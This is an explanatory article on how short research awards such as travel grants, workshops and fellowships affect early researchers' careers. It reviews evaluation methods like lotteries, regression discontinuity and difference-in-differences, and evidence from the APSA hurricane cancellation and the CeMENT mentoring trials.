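# Do Short Fellowships and Travel Grants Change the Careers of Early Researchers?

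## What short research awards are and how their effect on a career is measured

Universities, learned societies, charities and governments all give small, time-limited awards to early researchers, meaning people from about the end of a first degree to a few years past the doctorate. A *short award* is any grant, fellowship or funded place that lasts from a few days to about three years, and a *brief award* is one that lasts under six months. For example, a society may pay a student's fare to its annual meeting, or a government agency may pay a new PhD's living costs for two or three years.

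Funders hope these awards will lead recipients to publish more, stay in research, find collaborators or take up a topic that too few people work on. It is hard to tell whether an award caused any of these outcomes, mostly because funders pick people who seem likely to succeed, and such people often succeed without help.

### Types of award

A *travel grant* is a small sum that pays for attending a conference or meeting. The American Society of Plant Biologists' *Travel Awards* include fifteen awards of up to $500. The American Society for Microbiology offered $1,000 and free registration to five people at each of three linked 2026 meetings. The GARD Conference's *Call for Participation Grant Applications* lists grants of $100 to $2,500 for a June 2026 meeting in Tennessee.

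These awards differ more in purpose than in amount. ASPB aims to bring in people who need the money. ASM rewards outstanding abstracts, and its winners may well have attended anyway. The European Consortium for Sociological Research (ECSR) limits its awards of up to €1,000 to applicants from institutions in listed countries (*Annual conference travel grants*). ECSR, ASM and GARD all require applicants to have work to present, so their recipients are already doing research when they receive the money.

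A workshop or summer programme brings a group together for some days or weeks to learn a method or a subject. Organisers often provide teaching, a room and meals instead of money, so the value per person is hard to state. Workshop funding can overlap with travel grants. The University of Edinburgh's *Travelling and training fellowships* lists a scheme from the journal *Disease Models & Mechanisms* that covers conferences, workshops and training courses.

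A *mobility grant* pays the costs of a research stay at another institution, usually abroad. *Scientific Exchange Grants* from EMBO, a European life-science organisation, cover travel and subsistence for visits of seven to 90 days, but not courses, conferences or laboratory fees. They are meant to start new collaborations between the home and host laboratories. The Company of Biologists, which publishes biology journals, offers graduate students and postdocs up to £3,000 for similar visits (*About Travelling Fellowships*).

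A residency places a researcher in a host organisation, often a company laboratory or a non-profit institute, for several months to about a year. The host pays a salary or stipend and usually provides a supervisor and a research problem. Some hosts also treat a residency as a long job interview, which complicates later counts of how many residents found jobs.

Fellowships are the longest of these awards and by far the most expensive. The US National Institutes of Health's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) sets a new postdoc's first-year stipend at $63,480 and limits postdoctoral support to three years. At current rates, three years come to $191,760 before allowances, or nearly four hundred travel awards of $500. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026* run for 12 to 24 months, and fellows who go outside Europe must return for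 a further year. The UK Research Office (UKRO, 2023) lists the monthly EU contribution as €5,990 for living costs and €710 for mobility. MSCA fellowships require a move between countries, so they also serve as mobility grants.

### Four outcomes, and what the usual measures miss

*Publication* is the easiest outcome to count. Evaluators look up a person's papers in a bibliographic database such as Scopus or OpenAlex, and sometimes count citations too. If five people write a paper, a plain count gives each of them a whole paper and fractional counting gives each a fifth. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) reports that early-career researchers list more papers while their fractional output declines. The choice of count matters when evaluating travel grants and research stays, because both are meant to introduce people to possible co-authors. A recipient who joins three more author lists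 looks more productive on the plain count, even if the total amount of work is the same.

Databases may also split one author's papers between two identities or merge two authors into one, a problem that *Dynamics of co-authorship and productivity across different fields of scientific research* lists among its limitations. Losing one paper this way halves the record of a doctoral student who has two, though it hardly matters for a professor with 200.

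*Retention* means staying in research, or in a given field, some years after the award. Measuring it directly requires data on where people work. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, explain that nobody has such data on a large scale across the world, so they count scientists as having left science when they stop publishing. By that measure, about a third of scientists who first published in 2000 had left within five years, and about half within ten. Some of them surely hadn't left in the ordinary sense, since a person who stops publishing may be teaching, running a department, or doing research for a company or ministry that keeps its results private.

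The measure also takes years to give a result. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) uses a common kind of rule that counts five years without a paper as an exit. Its data ended in July 2024, so only people whose last paper came out in 2018 or earlier could count as having left, and the status of the rest was undecided. Under this rule, a funder that awarded fellowships in 2024 would have to wait until about 2030 to learn that a fellow had quit straight afterwards.

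*With whom do researchers collaborate and why?* quotes Katz and Martin's definition of collaboration as the "working together of individuals to achieve a common goal". Evaluators nearly always measure it by co-authorship, because the records exist. But technicians and research assistants often collaborate without becoming authors, and some authors do little of the work. *South-south collaboration on HIV/AIDS prevention and treatment research* adds that some collaborations never produce a joint paper. This is a serious problem when evaluating a three-month laboratory visit, which may lead to a shared grant application or a borrowed technique that doesn't appear in a list of co-authors.

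A funder trying to build a field cares most about *topic choice*. Researchers infer it from the words in a person's papers, the journals and conferences that publish them, or the work they cite. These methods work only for people who keep publishing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which follows scientists at two leading machine-learning conferences, finds that the people who drop out of its data are mainly junior, with few papers and citations, and these are the people short awards are for. A researcher can also change the topic label without changing the work, by putting a fashionable word in a title.

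Any of these outcomes can mislead depending on when it is measured. Some awards bring only *acceleration*, where the recipient reaches a post or a result sooner than they otherwise would. The recipient is ahead of a similar person without the award after two years, but the two may be level after ten. An award can also cause *displacement*, where the recipient takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. This changes the recipient's career without adding anyone to the field, and a study that follows only recipients cannot detect it.

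### The selection effect

Suppose a programme has 400 applicants for 100 places, and three years later 80 of its 100 alumni work in research. If 70 of the 100 would have been in research anyway, the programme added ten researchers, and the 80% figure overstates its effect.

The 70% is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened to the same people without the award. An evaluator who doesn't have that figure may compare alumni with the 300 rejected applicants instead. Suppose 40% of the rejected applicants are in research after three years, compared with 80% of alumni. Only ten points of that 40-point gap (80 minus 70) come from the award. The other 30 (70 minus 40) are the *selection effect*, the part of recipients' later success that comes from having picked promising people. Crediting the programme with the whole gap would overstate its effect, and the error grows as the panel gets better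 at picking promising people.

More data on alumni will not produce the 70%. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain why in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them ever happens, so the effect on any single person is unknowable. A study can estimate the missing figure for a group, and studies of short awards have tried to do so in four ways.

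### Randomised trials

In a funding lottery, the funder draws lots among applicants, usually those good enough to fund, and some years later an evaluator compares the winners with the losers. Because the draw is random, the two groups should be alike in talent, ambition and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The losers' success rate therefore estimates how often the winners would have succeeded without the award.

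A lottery trial estimates an award's average effect on the applicants in the lottery. It can't show which individuals benefited, and its result may not hold for other groups. For example, a lottery among borderline applicants doesn't measure the award's effect on the strongest ones. If losing applicants find other funding, the trial measures the award's effect compared with those alternatives, which may be what the funder wants to know. The main obstacle to these trials is that funders dislike allocating money by lottery when they believe they can allocate it on merit.

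### Regression discontinuity

Many funders already collect the data for the next design, *regression discontinuity*, because their reviewers score every application and everyone at or above a cutoff gets the award. The design estimates the award's effect by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, the *near-miss applicants*. If the cutoff is 7, an applicant who scored 7.1 is probably much like one who scored 6.9, but only the first gets the award. The evaluator plots later success against score, fits a line to the points on each side of the cutoff, and measures the vertical gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

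Cattaneo and Titiunik (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, trace the method to a 1960 study of whether public recognition changed students' attitudes to education. They regard manipulation of scores as the most serious threat to it. If a reviewer who knows the line raises a favourite's score from 6.9 to 7.1, the applicants just above and just below the line are no longer comparable. Evaluators can check for this by looking for an unusual number of scores just above the line, or for a jump at the line in the number of papers applicants had published before the award, which the award can't have caused.

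The design has another limit that no check removes. It estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the award, X is the score and c the cutoff. In words, it is the average effect on people who score exactly at the line. The lowest-ranked person who still gets the award is the *marginal recipient*, and the estimate is about people like that.

Suppose the stronger 50 of the 100 recipients have a 90% chance of staying in research with or without the award, while the award raises the weaker 50's chance from 50% to 70%. The averages are still 70% without the award and 80% with it. A regression discontinuity would find an effect of about 20 points, because that is the true effect near the cutoff. This is the right figure for a funder considering extra places, which would go to applicants near the cutoff. It would mislead a funder asking what the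 whole programme achieved, because the average effect is only 10 points. If the strongest applicants benefited most, the estimate would be too low for the whole programme.

Evaluators can try to estimate the effect on applicants away from the cutoff, but only with further assumptions. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) uses the slope of the effect at the cutoff. If the effect barely changes with score there, it plausibly extends to applicants with slightly higher or lower scores. Whether it extends to the highest-scoring applicants is still a guess.

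### Natural experiments

Events sometimes sort people much as a lottery would. If a ministry halves its fellowship budget after applications have closed, for example, that year's applicants face much worse odds than the previous year's, for reasons unrelated to their ability. The political scientist Thad Dunning calls this "as-if random" assignment. In regression discontinuity, which he treats as a relative of the standard natural experiment, the as-if-random part is which side of a threshold a person lands on.

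Such studies can use existing records to cover thousands of people, including people who would never have agreed to enter a trial. Their weakness is that the evaluator has to argue that the event was unrelated to people's prospects and changed nothing else that affects their careers. In the ministry's case that argument could easily fail, because a government that halves fellowships may be cutting university jobs in the same budget. Evaluators also can't choose which events occur, so the award they can study may not be the one the funder is considering.

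### Participant surveys

The cheapest method is to survey recipients. Surveys can be done within weeks of the award and can record things that databases leave out, such as a job in a company, a collaboration that produced no paper, or a talk that changed what someone chose to work on.

Surveys can't observe what would have happened without the award. Asking people whether they found the programme useful has no bearing on the 70%. Asking whether they would be in research without it does, but their answers are guesses, often given to the organisation that paid for it. Those who left the field are probably also the least likely to reply. Surveys are good for learning how an award might have helped, but much weaker for learning how much it helped.

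### Reading a result that is "not significant"

Suppose the programme above runs a proper lottery with 100 winners and 100 losers, and the results match the true figures exactly: 80% of winners and 70% of losers stay in research. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that such an interval covers the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, provided the study's assumptions hold. This interval includes zero, so by convention the result is "not significant", even though the award worked and the best single estimate, ten points, is correct. It would be wrong to report that the lottery found fellowships have no effect.

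The width of the confidence interval helps distinguish a small effect from an inconclusive result. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes two simulated experiments that both have a P value of about 0.6 and group averages close to 1,000. With 50 observations per group, the interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50, so any effect is small. With three per group, it runs from −177 to 277, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

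Medical researchers have done some harm by treating a statistically nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that enrolled 100 patients when it needed 1,800 by its own calculation. The trial's report declared two treatments equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for a difference of 20 percentage points in cure rates. The paper also cites 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were statistically significant on their own, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

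Studies of short awards are prone to the same problem because the programmes are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, a lottery needs about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all. Regression discontinuity needs three to four times the sample of a comparable trial, according to the US Institute of Education Sciences report *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*. A later working paper, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, uses data from four published studies and puts the requirement at 9 to 17 times. Both estimates come from schools, so they are only a rough guide here. If they applied to short awards, a programme with 400 applicants a year would need roughly four to 25 years of applicants to detect a ten-point effect at its funding line.

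## Paying for a trip to a conference

In 2017 the life-science journal eLife offered its early-career authors up to $1,000 each to present their work at a meeting of their choice. According to eLife's *Early-career researcher travel grants*, more than 180 people applied and 18 won. Senior editors chose the winners based on the quality of their submissions and how certain they were to present. The journal judged the scheme by the reports winners sent afterwards. One, who flew from Edinburgh to Singapore, described three potential collaborations and an invitation to speak at another institute. Another met a professor who could help supervise future PhD students.

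These accounts suggest how a trip might help, but winners wrote them soon after travelling, when a collaboration may be no more than a good conversation. The accounts also leave out the 160 or so applicants whom eLife turned down, some of whom probably went to similar meetings with other funding. The editors favoured people who were already sure to be presenting, so some winners would have travelled anyway, and in those cases the grant only saved somebody $1,000.

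The Scientific Committee on Oceanic Research (SCOR), an international body for ocean science, is more likely to be paying for trips that would not otherwise happen, because it supports students and recent graduates who live in developing countries. In *Enhancing Global Ocean Science Networks*, Twigg, Miloslavich and colleagues (2025) count over 1,300 recipients from 83 countries between 1999 and 2023. The grants cost more than $1.26 million in total, or about $1,000 each. Only 23 recipients lived in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income.

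These figures cover who travelled and where. Twigg and colleagues would like to know what became of the recipients, but people change institutions and lose touch. They also report that early-career researchers had trouble networking without help, so SCOR now requires organisers to plan for mentoring.

Neither sponsor compares its recipients with the applicants it turned down, so neither can separate the effect of the trip from the effect of picking good people. Economists have made more progress on the related question of what researchers lose when a conference doesn't happen.

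### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

About 3,000 people present at the American Political Science Association (APSA) meeting each year. The association cancelled its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, which listed thousands of people who had been due to meet.

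Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used that list to estimate how many collaborations went missing. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, needs a second group that the event left alone. They chose the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA), which is somewhat larger, has almost the same format and takes place in April, months before the storm. In its simplest form the estimate is

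effect = (APSA 2012 − APSA 2009–11) − (MPSA 2012 − MPSA 2009–11),

where each term is the share of participants who later wrote a paper with someone else from the same conference. The MPSA bracket captures whatever changed across political science in 2012, and subtracting it leaves the change peculiar to the cancelled meeting. The full regression also compares each person with themselves at other meetings, which removes stable differences in talent and sociability.

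The comparison assumes that the two meetings would have moved in parallel without the hurricane. Campos and colleagues checked that participants' earlier publications and co-authorships had moved in parallel. They also checked whether a boycott had biased the comparison. Before the storm, 1,109 academics had signed a petition against meeting in Louisiana because the state refused to recognise same-sex marriages, and some might have gone to the MPSA meeting instead. They found no sign of this.

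The data cover 17,467 people and about 86 million possible pairs. Two participants counted as collaborators if they shared a working paper one to three years after the conference, or a journal article roughly two to four years after it. The delay is meant to exclude papers that were nearly finished by the time of the conference. The study also excluded pairs who were presenting a paper together at the meeting.

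On average, 15.6% of participants later wrote with another participant. The cancellation reduced this share by 2.4 percentage points, which the authors describe as a 16% fall. The table shows the effect by type of co-author, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later co-author | Participants with one, per 100 | Change after cancellation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
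| Any other participant | 15.6 | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| From a different institution | 12.1 | −2.2 | −3.8 to −0.6 |
| From the same institution | 5.8 | −0.9 | −2.1 to +0.4 |
| From the same conference theme | 4.9 | −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.1 |
| New co-author | 14.1 | −1.9 | −3.5 to −0.2 |
| Existing co-author | 3.4 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

The losses were clearest between people at different institutions who worked on similar subjects, but the result for similar subjects is less reliable than it looks. Conference programmes list every author of a paper, including those who never meant to travel, so the researchers repeated the analysis on people who were sure to have attended. The overall effect stayed at 2.4 points, but the effect for similar subjects halved and was no longer significant. Sharing a session made no detectable difference in either sample.

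Campos and colleagues estimated that 76 fewer pairs of participants collaborated than expected, out of 8.8 million possible pairs for the 2012 meeting. Times Higher Education's news report on the study, *Lost in the storm* (2017), mistakenly described these as 76 unwritten papers, stating that participants should have produced 624 joint papers and produced only 548. Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the number of papers people published. They estimated 0.01 fewer papers per person, with an interval from 0.05 fewer to 0.03 more. The estimates suggest that participants who missed the meeting wrote with somebody else instead, but they are too imprecise to prove it.

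Swapping one co-author for another could still be worthwhile if the new one is a better match. Among pairs who did publish together, those from the cancelled meeting published in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, and were nine percentage points less likely to publish in the top quarter of journals. The authors think this is because a conference helps people find partners outside their usual circle. They found no sign that face-to-face discussion improved the co-authored papers already on the programme.

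They also ran a rough test of retention among participants with no earlier publications, a group that included the median participant. They checked whether the cancellation made these participants less likely to publish later, as a stand-in for leaving academia. The effects were weak and pointed in no consistent direction. APSA also hosts job interviews at its meeting, and those were cancelled too. Even so, the share of that year's candidates who found academic posts matched the years before and after, with slightly more postdocs and slightly fewer faculty jobs.

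### What 100 travel grants might add

If a funder pays for 100 people to attend a meeting like APSA's, and none of them could have gone otherwise, 15.6 would later co-author with another participant. Without the trip, about 13.2 would do so anyway, because people in the same field have other ways to meet. The grants therefore add 2.4 such co-authors (the interval in the table is 0.7 to 4.1).

Counting co-authorships instead of people gives a slightly higher rate. Each of the 76 lost pairs had two members, so the 4,203 people on the 2012 programme lost 152 co-authors in total, or 3.6 per 100 people.

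At SCOR's average of $1,000, the 100 grants cost $100,000, or about $42,000 for each person who gains a co-author. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that nobody could have gone without a grant. If 60 of the 100 would have found the money elsewhere, the $100,000 pays for only 40 extra trips, and about one person gains a co-author as a result.

The effects of a hurricane are only a rough guide to the effects of a travel grant. The storm kept everyone away, whereas a grant adds one person to a meeting that would happen anyway. About 80% of the participants worked in the United States. A recipient from a country with few researchers in the field might gain more from a meeting, or might struggle to keep a distant collaboration going afterwards.

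Because the effect is small, sponsors are also unlikely to find it in their own records. A lottery would need about 3,350 winners and the same number of losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.2% to 15.6%. SCOR has recorded about 1,300 recipients in 25 years. Among eLife's 18 winners, a rise of that size would mean fewer than 0.5 additional people on average.

### Citations, and whether newcomers gain most

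De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, applied the same comparison to papers instead of people. They tracked citations to 15,144 of the 29,142 papers from the eight meetings, covering every APSA paper and a random fifth of the MPSA papers. After four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. They estimate that the share would have been 5.7 points higher, or about 20%, if the meeting had gone ahead. The estimated gap after two years was about three points.

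The confidence interval for the four-year estimate runs from just above zero to 11 points. The estimate rises to 9.1 points when the researchers compare each writer's papers with that writer's papers at other meetings, but falls to 4.7 points and is no longer significant when they compare only closely matched papers. They found no clear effect at four years on a paper's chance of collecting five or more citations. The results suggest that presenting at a conference helps some papers get noticed at all, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

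Some of the citation gap may arise because fewer papers from the cancelled meeting were available to cite. Two years on, they were about six percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar, and the study counts a missing paper as uncited. De Leon and McQuillin call this channel "maturation", in which giving a talk and hearing comments helps an author finish a draft. In the other channel, "advertisement", people in the room learn that the paper exists. Comparing papers with those from the cancelled meeting probably understates maturation, since authors had already prepared their talks.

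The study first circulated as de Leon and McQuillin's 2014 working paper, years before it was published. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact* reported the result most appealing to funders of early researchers, that the gains in downloads went to newcomers and authors from lower-tier institutions, so conferences reduced inequality between institutions.

The published version still includes a finding about who gains, but it now concerns citations. Papers by authors outside the top 100 institutions, and by authors with no earlier publications, became less likely to receive any citation after the cancellation. Papers from institutions ranked 11 to 100 became less likely to reach ten citations. At the thresholds of five and ten citations, the largest losses were among authors with one or two earlier publications. More established authors lost mainly citations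 from people in their own session. De Leon and McQuillin infer this pattern largely from which groups show a significant effect, which is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of the difference between groups. They don't repeat the claim about inequality in their published conclusion.

The estimated gains shrank between the early reports and the published paper. Times Higher Education reported a gain of 17 to 26 downloads per paper in 15 months. The 2016 working-paper version of *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* reported 15 to 17 within two years, and the published version reports four to seven after about three. The published analysis uses a larger comparison group and excludes papers with more than 500 downloads, which may explain part of the drop. The 2016 abstract also reported the five-point citation gain after two years, whereas the published paper reports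 three points after two years and five after four.

Research in economics reached a contrary result on who gains. *Conference presentations and academic publishing* (2021), which covers more than 4,000 papers from three leading economics conferences, found that papers from these meetings were more likely to reach high-quality journals. The link was strongest for prominent authors and for men. According to VoxEU's *Conference presentations and academic publishing*, a summary of the same research, a conference helps predict where a paper is published but not whether it is published. This evidence is weaker than the hurricane studies because conference committees choose the papers, and there is no evidence of how the same papers would have done without being presented. The two results may also be compatible, since newcomers often fail to get even a first citation, while places in top journals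 mostly go to people who are already doing well.

### Small meetings, clashing talks and cheaper flights

Most conferences are far smaller than APSA's. Chai and Freeman's *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery* (2019) studied Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series of small scientific meetings. It compared changes in collaboration among attendees with changes among similar people who did not attend. Attendees who had never worked with anyone at the meeting became more likely to do so, and those who already had collaborators there were more likely to keep working with them.

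Junior researchers gained more in this study, as did people who lived near the venue and people with established ties to the conference. The findings are therefore mixed for travel-grant schemes, whose typical recipient is junior but also lives far away and is new to the meeting. People often choose to attend a Gordon conference because they already intend to work more in its subject. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for that choice with a second statistical method, but an unforeseeable cancellation provides cleaner evidence.

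Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, asked what a person learns from being in the room. Their data come from Confer, an app that let people at 25 computer science conferences mark the papers they wanted to hear about. The sample contains 2,481 users and 83,726 marked papers. When two of a user's chosen talks clashed, the user could attend only one. The authors treat such clashes as close to random once they have allowed for each paper's general appeal and each user's general habits, and they model the chance that a user later cites a paper as

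chance of citing = baseline + τ / (n + 1),

where n is the number of other chosen talks in the same slot and τ is the effect of being free to attend. With no clash the user gets the full effect, and with one clash half of it on average.

Within two years, users cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked through other routes, such as reading them online. Being free to hear the talk added 1.5 percentage points. It also raised the chance of citing unmarked papers in the same session from 0.4% to 0.9%. These estimates probably understate the effect of attending a talk, because the data record only whether the user's schedule allowed it.

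These are relative increases of 62.5% and 125%, but the absolute increases are small. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that the talks led to about 1,345 extra citations in total, or roughly half a citation per user. The gains came almost entirely from papers close to the user's earlier work, so hearing talks looks like a poor way to move people into a distant topic. Everyone in the data was using the conference's app, so the study compares hearing a talk with reading the paper and can't measure the effect of staying at home.

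Cheaper flights make it easier to visit people as well as to attend meetings. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) followed 758 pairs of chemists at American universities who wrote together at some point. After the low-cost airline Southwest opened a route between a pair's cities, fares fell by 17 to 19% and joint papers rose by 30 to 110%. Collaboration had not been rising beforehand, and the estimated effect was close to zero on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years. Both results support the view that lower fares caused the increase.

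The base is again low. The average pair produced about 0.11 joint papers a year, so the increase is between 0.03 and 0.12 papers a year, or one extra paper per pair every eight to 30 years. The chemists were also faculty members with an average age of almost 50. An earlier version of the study, *Did Cheaper Flights Change the Direction of Science?*, reported that younger scientists responded most, but the abstract of the published version doesn't mention age and instead emphasizes productive scientists with weaker local colleagues. A lower fare also lasts for years and allows repeated visits, whereas a travel grant pays for one trip.

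### A conference meant to change people's plans

Some conferences aim more to draw people into a cause than to share research. EAGx conferences do this for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has directed many people towards AI safety. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who sat on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees before the event and six months after it, and asked the same questions of people who hadn't attended. The questions covered attitudes, as well as behaviour such as going to events, donating and making friends in the movement. They found no significant effect of attending.

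The comparison is weak, partly because attendees were already more involved than non-attendees before the conference. They had more friends in the movement and had been to more events, so many may have had little room to become more involved. The groups were also small, with 38 attendees and 40 others. The observed differences were around 0.2 on the answer scales, equivalent to a fifth of attendees moving up one step. A comparison of this size has only about a 23% chance of detecting such a shift, and an 80% chance would require around 200 people in each group. By the reasoning on non-significant results in the previous section, the survey rules out a large average change but not a modest one.

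Organisers also reply that an average is the wrong thing to measure. If one attendee in 50 changes career after a conversation at the conference and the other 49 go on as before, the event may have been well worth its cost, but a survey of 38 people would probably miss that person. This is plausible, and some attendees do credit their first EAGx with changing their careers. But they are relying on their own beliefs about what would have happened otherwise, and people who have just changed career are inclined to look for the moment that caused it. Testing the claim would take a much larger comparison group. One way to build it is to follow people who were accepted but couldn't come, pooled across several years of conferences.

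### Attending online

Online attendance costs a funder far less than a flight, so it matters whether it brings the same benefits. *Report on the Future of Conferences* (2023) favors meeting in person, arguing that chance encounters and unplanned conversations lead to ideas and partnerships that online tools support poorly. This is the opinion of experienced conference-goers, and the report offers no measurements to support it.

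The studies above don't settle whether attending in person helps more than attending online. The hurricane studies compare attending a conference in person with no conference at all. Teplitskiy and colleagues come closest, because every paper in their data was available online and hearing the talk still raised citations. But they compare a live talk with a written paper, not with a video call. They do suggest one reason the two might differ. Closing a video window is less awkward than walking out of a room, so an online audience may hear fewer of the talks it didn't choose.

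During the pandemic, SCOR covered registration fees for more than 20 people at each of two conferences that had moved online. Twigg and colleagues expect hybrid meetings to reach more people at a lower cost per person, but think the benefits of networking will be harder to provide.

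## Running a workshop or summer programme

At a large conference, newcomers have to find useful people for themselves. A workshop organiser can decide who sits together, for how long and what they do, and can recruit senior people who agree to spend their time on junior ones. Workshops are also easier to evaluate than travel grants, because organisers can use a lottery to choose among applicants when there are too many, or to assign participants to rooms. Economists and medical researchers have both run workshops this way, and a small American science funder has come close.

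### Two days of mentoring for economists

*Mentoring Female Assistant Professors Enhances Their Success*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in 1998 women earned 30% of new economics PhDs in the United States but held only 14% of associate professorships and 6% of full professorships in PhD-granting departments. An American Economic Association committee that tracks women's careers ran a pilot mentoring workshop with 40 junior economists. The organisers handpicked the participants from top universities, so nobody could tell how much of their later success came from the workshop.

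The committee's next programme, CeMENT, began in 2004 as a randomised trial. More than 80 women applied each time, typically assistant professors about three years past the PhD. The organisers discarded incomplete or unsuitable applications, sorted the rest by research field and drew lots within each field. For example, five of eight labour economists might get places. This let the organisers group each winner with people who worked on similar questions, and it left a comparison group in each field. They told both groups that the draw was random.

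The workshop took place alongside the AEA's annual meeting. Participants worked in groups of four or five with one or two senior women from the same field. Each participant had circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group spent about an hour on each one. Between these sessions, panels of mentors spoke to everyone about publishing, grants, networking, teaching, work-life balance and how universities decide whether to give an assistant professor tenure, a permanent post.

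Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, reported on the first three workshops, where 126 women won places and 91 did not. After one year they found little difference between the two groups, as expected in a field where papers take a long time to appear. They had five-year data only for the 79 women in the 2004 draw. After five years, the women who won places had published about three more papers each than those who did not, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have one in a top-tier journal.

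In the 2006 draw, every applicant from a top-ten department won a place by chance, so the winners already had an advantage. When Blau and colleagues adjusted for this, the three-year gain in the chance of a top-tier paper fell from 20 percentage points to nine. The five-year estimates changed less, to 2.7 extra papers and a 20-point gain in the chance of a top-tier paper, but the 95% intervals are very wide (−0.2 to 5.5 papers, and 1 to 39 points).

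It took longer to see whether the extra papers led to jobs. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) followed up the six cohorts from 2004 to 2014 in autumn 2018. They included only women at least seven years past the PhD, which left 202 who had won places and 163 who had not.

Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 of those attended a later workshop. Counting these 28 as winners would have biased the comparison, because women who apply twice are probably more persistent than average. Ginther and colleagues instead compared the groups as first drawn, then scaled up the gap to allow for the losers who attended later. For instance, if 17% of losers eventually attend, a gap of 8.3 points between the groups implies that attending has an effect of about ten points.

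The table gives their main results, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Position in autumn 2018 | Share of all 365 women (%) | Effect of attending (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0 | +11.0 | 0.0 to +22.0 |
| The same, at a top-100 institution | 28.2 | +15.9 | +4.7 to +27.1 |
| Tenured anywhere | 55.1 | −5.3 | −16.9 to +6.3 |
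| Tenured at a top-50 institution | 12.6 | +9.3 | +1.3 to +17.3 |
| Tenured at an unranked institution | 18.6 | −12.0 | −21.6 to −2.4 |
| Job outside academia | 23.3 | −9.5 | −19.9 to +0.9 |

The first row comes closest to measuring retention. An 11-point gain from two days of mentoring would be remarkable, but the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to twice that. The fall in non-academic jobs is largely the same result, since more people staying in academia means fewer working outside it. That fall is no longer significant, even at the 10% level, when the researchers drop the last cohort.

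Attending did not make women more likely to have tenure, but it seems to have moved some of them from tenured posts at unranked institutions towards higher-ranked ones. If the share in tenured or tenure-track jobs rose by 11 points while the share with tenure fell by five, the additional women must have been on the tenure track but not yet tenured. Some will have won tenure since 2018 and others will have left, so a later count could show a larger effect on tenure or a smaller one on retention.

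The gain in top-50 tenure is also the one most likely to have come at other candidates' expense, because those departments hire few people. Some of those candidates may have been women who lost the CeMENT draw.

The evidence on publications is stronger. Winners published 1.6 more papers before tenure than losers (interval 0.4 to 2.8), and 0.2 more in the top five journals. The early gain in federal grants has mostly faded. The 2020 paper describes the remaining 0.15 extra grants per woman as significant, but the interval in its table includes zero.

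### Where the extra papers came from

An obvious explanation is that women met co-authors at the workshop. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) tested this on 512 women from the first eight cohorts, 273 of whom had won places in their first draw. Women who attended gained 3.0 more co-authors before tenure (interval 1.2 to 4.9), compared with an average of 5.9. They also published 1.6 more papers (0.7 to 2.4) and received 43 more citations to them (9 to 77).

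The new co-authors were almost never people from the workshop. Ginther and Na searched 3,161 papers and found only 20 that women co-wrote with a mentor or someone from their own cohort. Leaving those papers out barely changed the gain in co-authors. They had expected the opposite, and they conclude that the workshop's main contribution was information and advice, which helped women find collaborators elsewhere.

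The trial can't confirm that explanation, because it randomised the whole workshop and not its parts. When Ginther and Na adjusted for the number of co-authors each woman gained, the effect on papers fell from 1.6 to 0.6, while the effect on top-tier papers didn't change. The adjustment can't show that the extra co-authors led to two-thirds of the extra papers, because a woman who writes one more paper with a new colleague adds to both counts at once. The increase would also be smaller than 1.6 if credit for each paper were divided among its co-authors.

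The two cohorts added in the 2021 study are also less cleanly random. After 2014 the organisers gave women who had lost an earlier draw another chance to attend. In the enlarged sample, the losers had on average finished their PhDs a year later than the winners and were more likely to have started at an unranked institution. Ginther and Na adjusted for some of this. The gains were slightly larger in the sample from the 2020 study, which excludes those cohorts, at 3.5 co-authors and 1.9 papers.

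Some of the benefit may have come after the two-day workshop. A CeMENT mentor, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes groups whose members e-mailed one another every month with what they had finished and what they planned next. They read each other's drafts and tenure statements, met at conferences and invited each other to give seminars. Many groups kept this up until everyone had tenure, while others did much less. If the monthly e-mails mattered, a short workshop led to years of peer pressure for very little money, but members of the keenest groups might have done best anyway.

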